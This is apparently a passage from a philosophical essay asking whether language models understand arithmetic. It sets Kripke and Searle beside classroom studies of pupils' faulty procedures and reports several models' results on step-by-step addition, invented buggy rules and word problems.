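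In the solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein, we can say someone means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough for us to accept her as one of the people who add. Barman and colleagues think models differ because other people continually correct a speaker, while a model faces only a fixed set of test questions. That is true during a test, but users correct chatbots every day and developers train new versions partly on people's judgements of the old ones, so the difference is smaller than it seems.

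### Pupils who follow rules

Teachers regularly have to decide whether a pupil is adding badly or doing something else well. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton gave this example of a pupil's work:

| Sum | Pupil's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 41 + 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 328 + 917 | 1,345 | 1,245 |
| 989 + 52 | 1,141 | 1,041 |
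| 66 + 887 | 1,053 | 953 |
| 216 + 13 | 229 | 229 |

The pupil is following a rule exactly, although she looks careless. She never resets the carry to zero, just as a child might forget to fold down the fingers she uses to count carries. In 328 + 917, the units make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1. The tens make 4 with the carry. Nothing should carry into the hundreds, but she adds the old 1 again and gets 13 instead of 12. Her method can be applied to numbers of any length, but it computes something other than addition.

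In 1973, Stanley Erlwanger interviewed Benny, a twelve-year-old who was doing well in a course where pupils worked through booklets at their own pace and took tests marked from an answer key. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2. By this rule 4/11 and 11/4 are both 1.5, which didn't bother him. He thought of mathematics as a large collection of rules that somebody had made up. His teachers hadn't noticed, because he got enough answers right to pass.

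The psychologist Richard Skemp (1976) distinguished instrumental understanding, or "rules without reasons", from relational understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why. He described a pupil who had learned to find an area by multiplying length by breadth. Asked for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards, the pupil answered 300 square centimetres, saying that area is always in square centimetres. Skemp compared such pupils to a visitor who knows a few fixed routes through a town and gets lost after a wrong turn because she has no mental map to help her find another way.

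A teacher who suspects that a pupil has only instrumental understanding can ask her to explain why she carries a 1, or whether 66 + 887 could be more than 1,000. The teacher can also change the notation, or give her counters and ask her to show what the sum means. These tests would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who would say that the pupil may always have meant "quount" by "count", but they would have exposed Benny's rule in a few minutes.

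### Giving a language model the same tests

A language model can explain carrying very well, but this is weaker evidence than it would be from a child. Few children have read thousands of explanations of carrying, and Claude described carrying a 1 in a sum where it doesn't seem to have done so. A stricter test is to give a model a rule and have it write down every step. Barman and colleagues did this with a rule that repeatedly removes the last digit of each number, adds the two digits and the carry, and puts the result at the front of the answer. For 4,997 + 2,006, it goes like this:

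| Step | First number | Second number | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4997 | 2006 | 0 | |
| 1 | 499 | 200 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 49 | 20 | 1 | 03 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 003 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7003 |

Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote every step correctly in only 24 of them. In the other 66, it must have reached the answer some other way or recovered from a slip. At 35 digits, it got 39% right, while Llama 3.1 70B got none right, down from 82% at five digits. Getting right answers from wrong steps gives some reason to doubt that a model understands addition, though it may simply be better at its own method than at the one it had to use.

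Absurd answers are also easy to test for. Brown and Burton turned their collection of faulty rules into a game in which trainee teachers had to work out what an imaginary pupil was doing. A tester could show a language model the five sums above and ask what the pupil would answer for 275 + 148. The pupil would answer 523, and to predict this the model has to follow a wrong rule while knowing the right one. The tester should invent new faulty rules, since the old ones are published and the model may have seen them in training.

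In Kreitner and colleagues' test, GPT-5 could estimate long products but not calculate them when it wrote few steps. Benny, by contrast, could apply his rule exactly but had no idea how big the answer should be. A teacher might well say that GPT-5, although it would have failed more of her tests, had the better grasp of what the numbers were.

Changing the notation has given mixed results. Most of the models that Yan and colleagues tested did far worse with unfamiliar symbols, though the drop was much smaller for some that could reason at length. *Semantic Deception* proposes a harder test, which puts sums in contexts with distracting meanings to see whether a model can ignore them and add. A pocket calculator could never fail in that way, because it has no associations with the symbols it processes. A model that failed would be worse at addition than Cal, but it would fail because it had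 learned what the distracting words usually go with.

Barman and colleagues also tested whether models can apply arithmetic to described situations. They took 214 school word problems and paired each with another that had the same structure but a different story. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a formula for her income, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*. It then had to use that formula to work out the income of a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485.

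Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when solving the second problem directly, with 91.6% and 90.2% correct. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, so the similar direct scores had hidden a real difference between the two models. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of the problems and answered 181 of those correctly. With the largest numbers tested, it answered only 90 of the 191 correctly.

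In those cases the model set up the right calculation but got the wrong result. Skemp's pupil multiplied 20 by 15 correctly but didn't know what the result was the area of. If understanding arithmetic includes knowing when to subtract and when to multiply, Qwen3-32B did better at that than at calculating. The test has limits, because the researchers told the models which quantities to replace with letters, and some of the original problems may have been in the training text. The leading models of 2026 are also well ahead of these and would probably score higher.

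### Why Searle would accept none of this

Searle could imagine himself passing each of these tests in Chinese. With the right rule book, he would hand out a correct explanation of carrying, object to an absurd total and solve the problem about the eggs, all without knowing that any of it was about numbers. If the tester used real counters and a camera, Searle would reply, as he did about the robot, that the camera only sends him more symbols.

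According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle restated his conclusion in 2010 as the claim that running a program isn't sufficient for consciousness or intentionality, because a description of the program leaves out the biological powers by which a brain causes thought. A teacher can't detect those powers by questioning a pupil, because the answers show only what the pupil does with numbers, and Searle held that a program could make a machine do all of that.

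Searle could still trust the same tests with children. A teacher who asks a girl why she carries a 1 already believes that she has thoughts and wants to find out what they are. Skemp and Erlwanger never had to ask whether their pupils had minds. So Searle could say that the tests distinguish good from poor understanding in creatures that understand something, and that using them on a machine assumes that it understands something, which is what we wanted to find out.

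That is a fair point about where the tests came from, but it means that, for Searle, a model would understand as little about numbers as his adding machine does, whether it passed all of the tests or failed all of them. People who don't think understanding requires consciousness can treat the tests as they do with children, and say that a model understands arithmetic to the extent that it passes.
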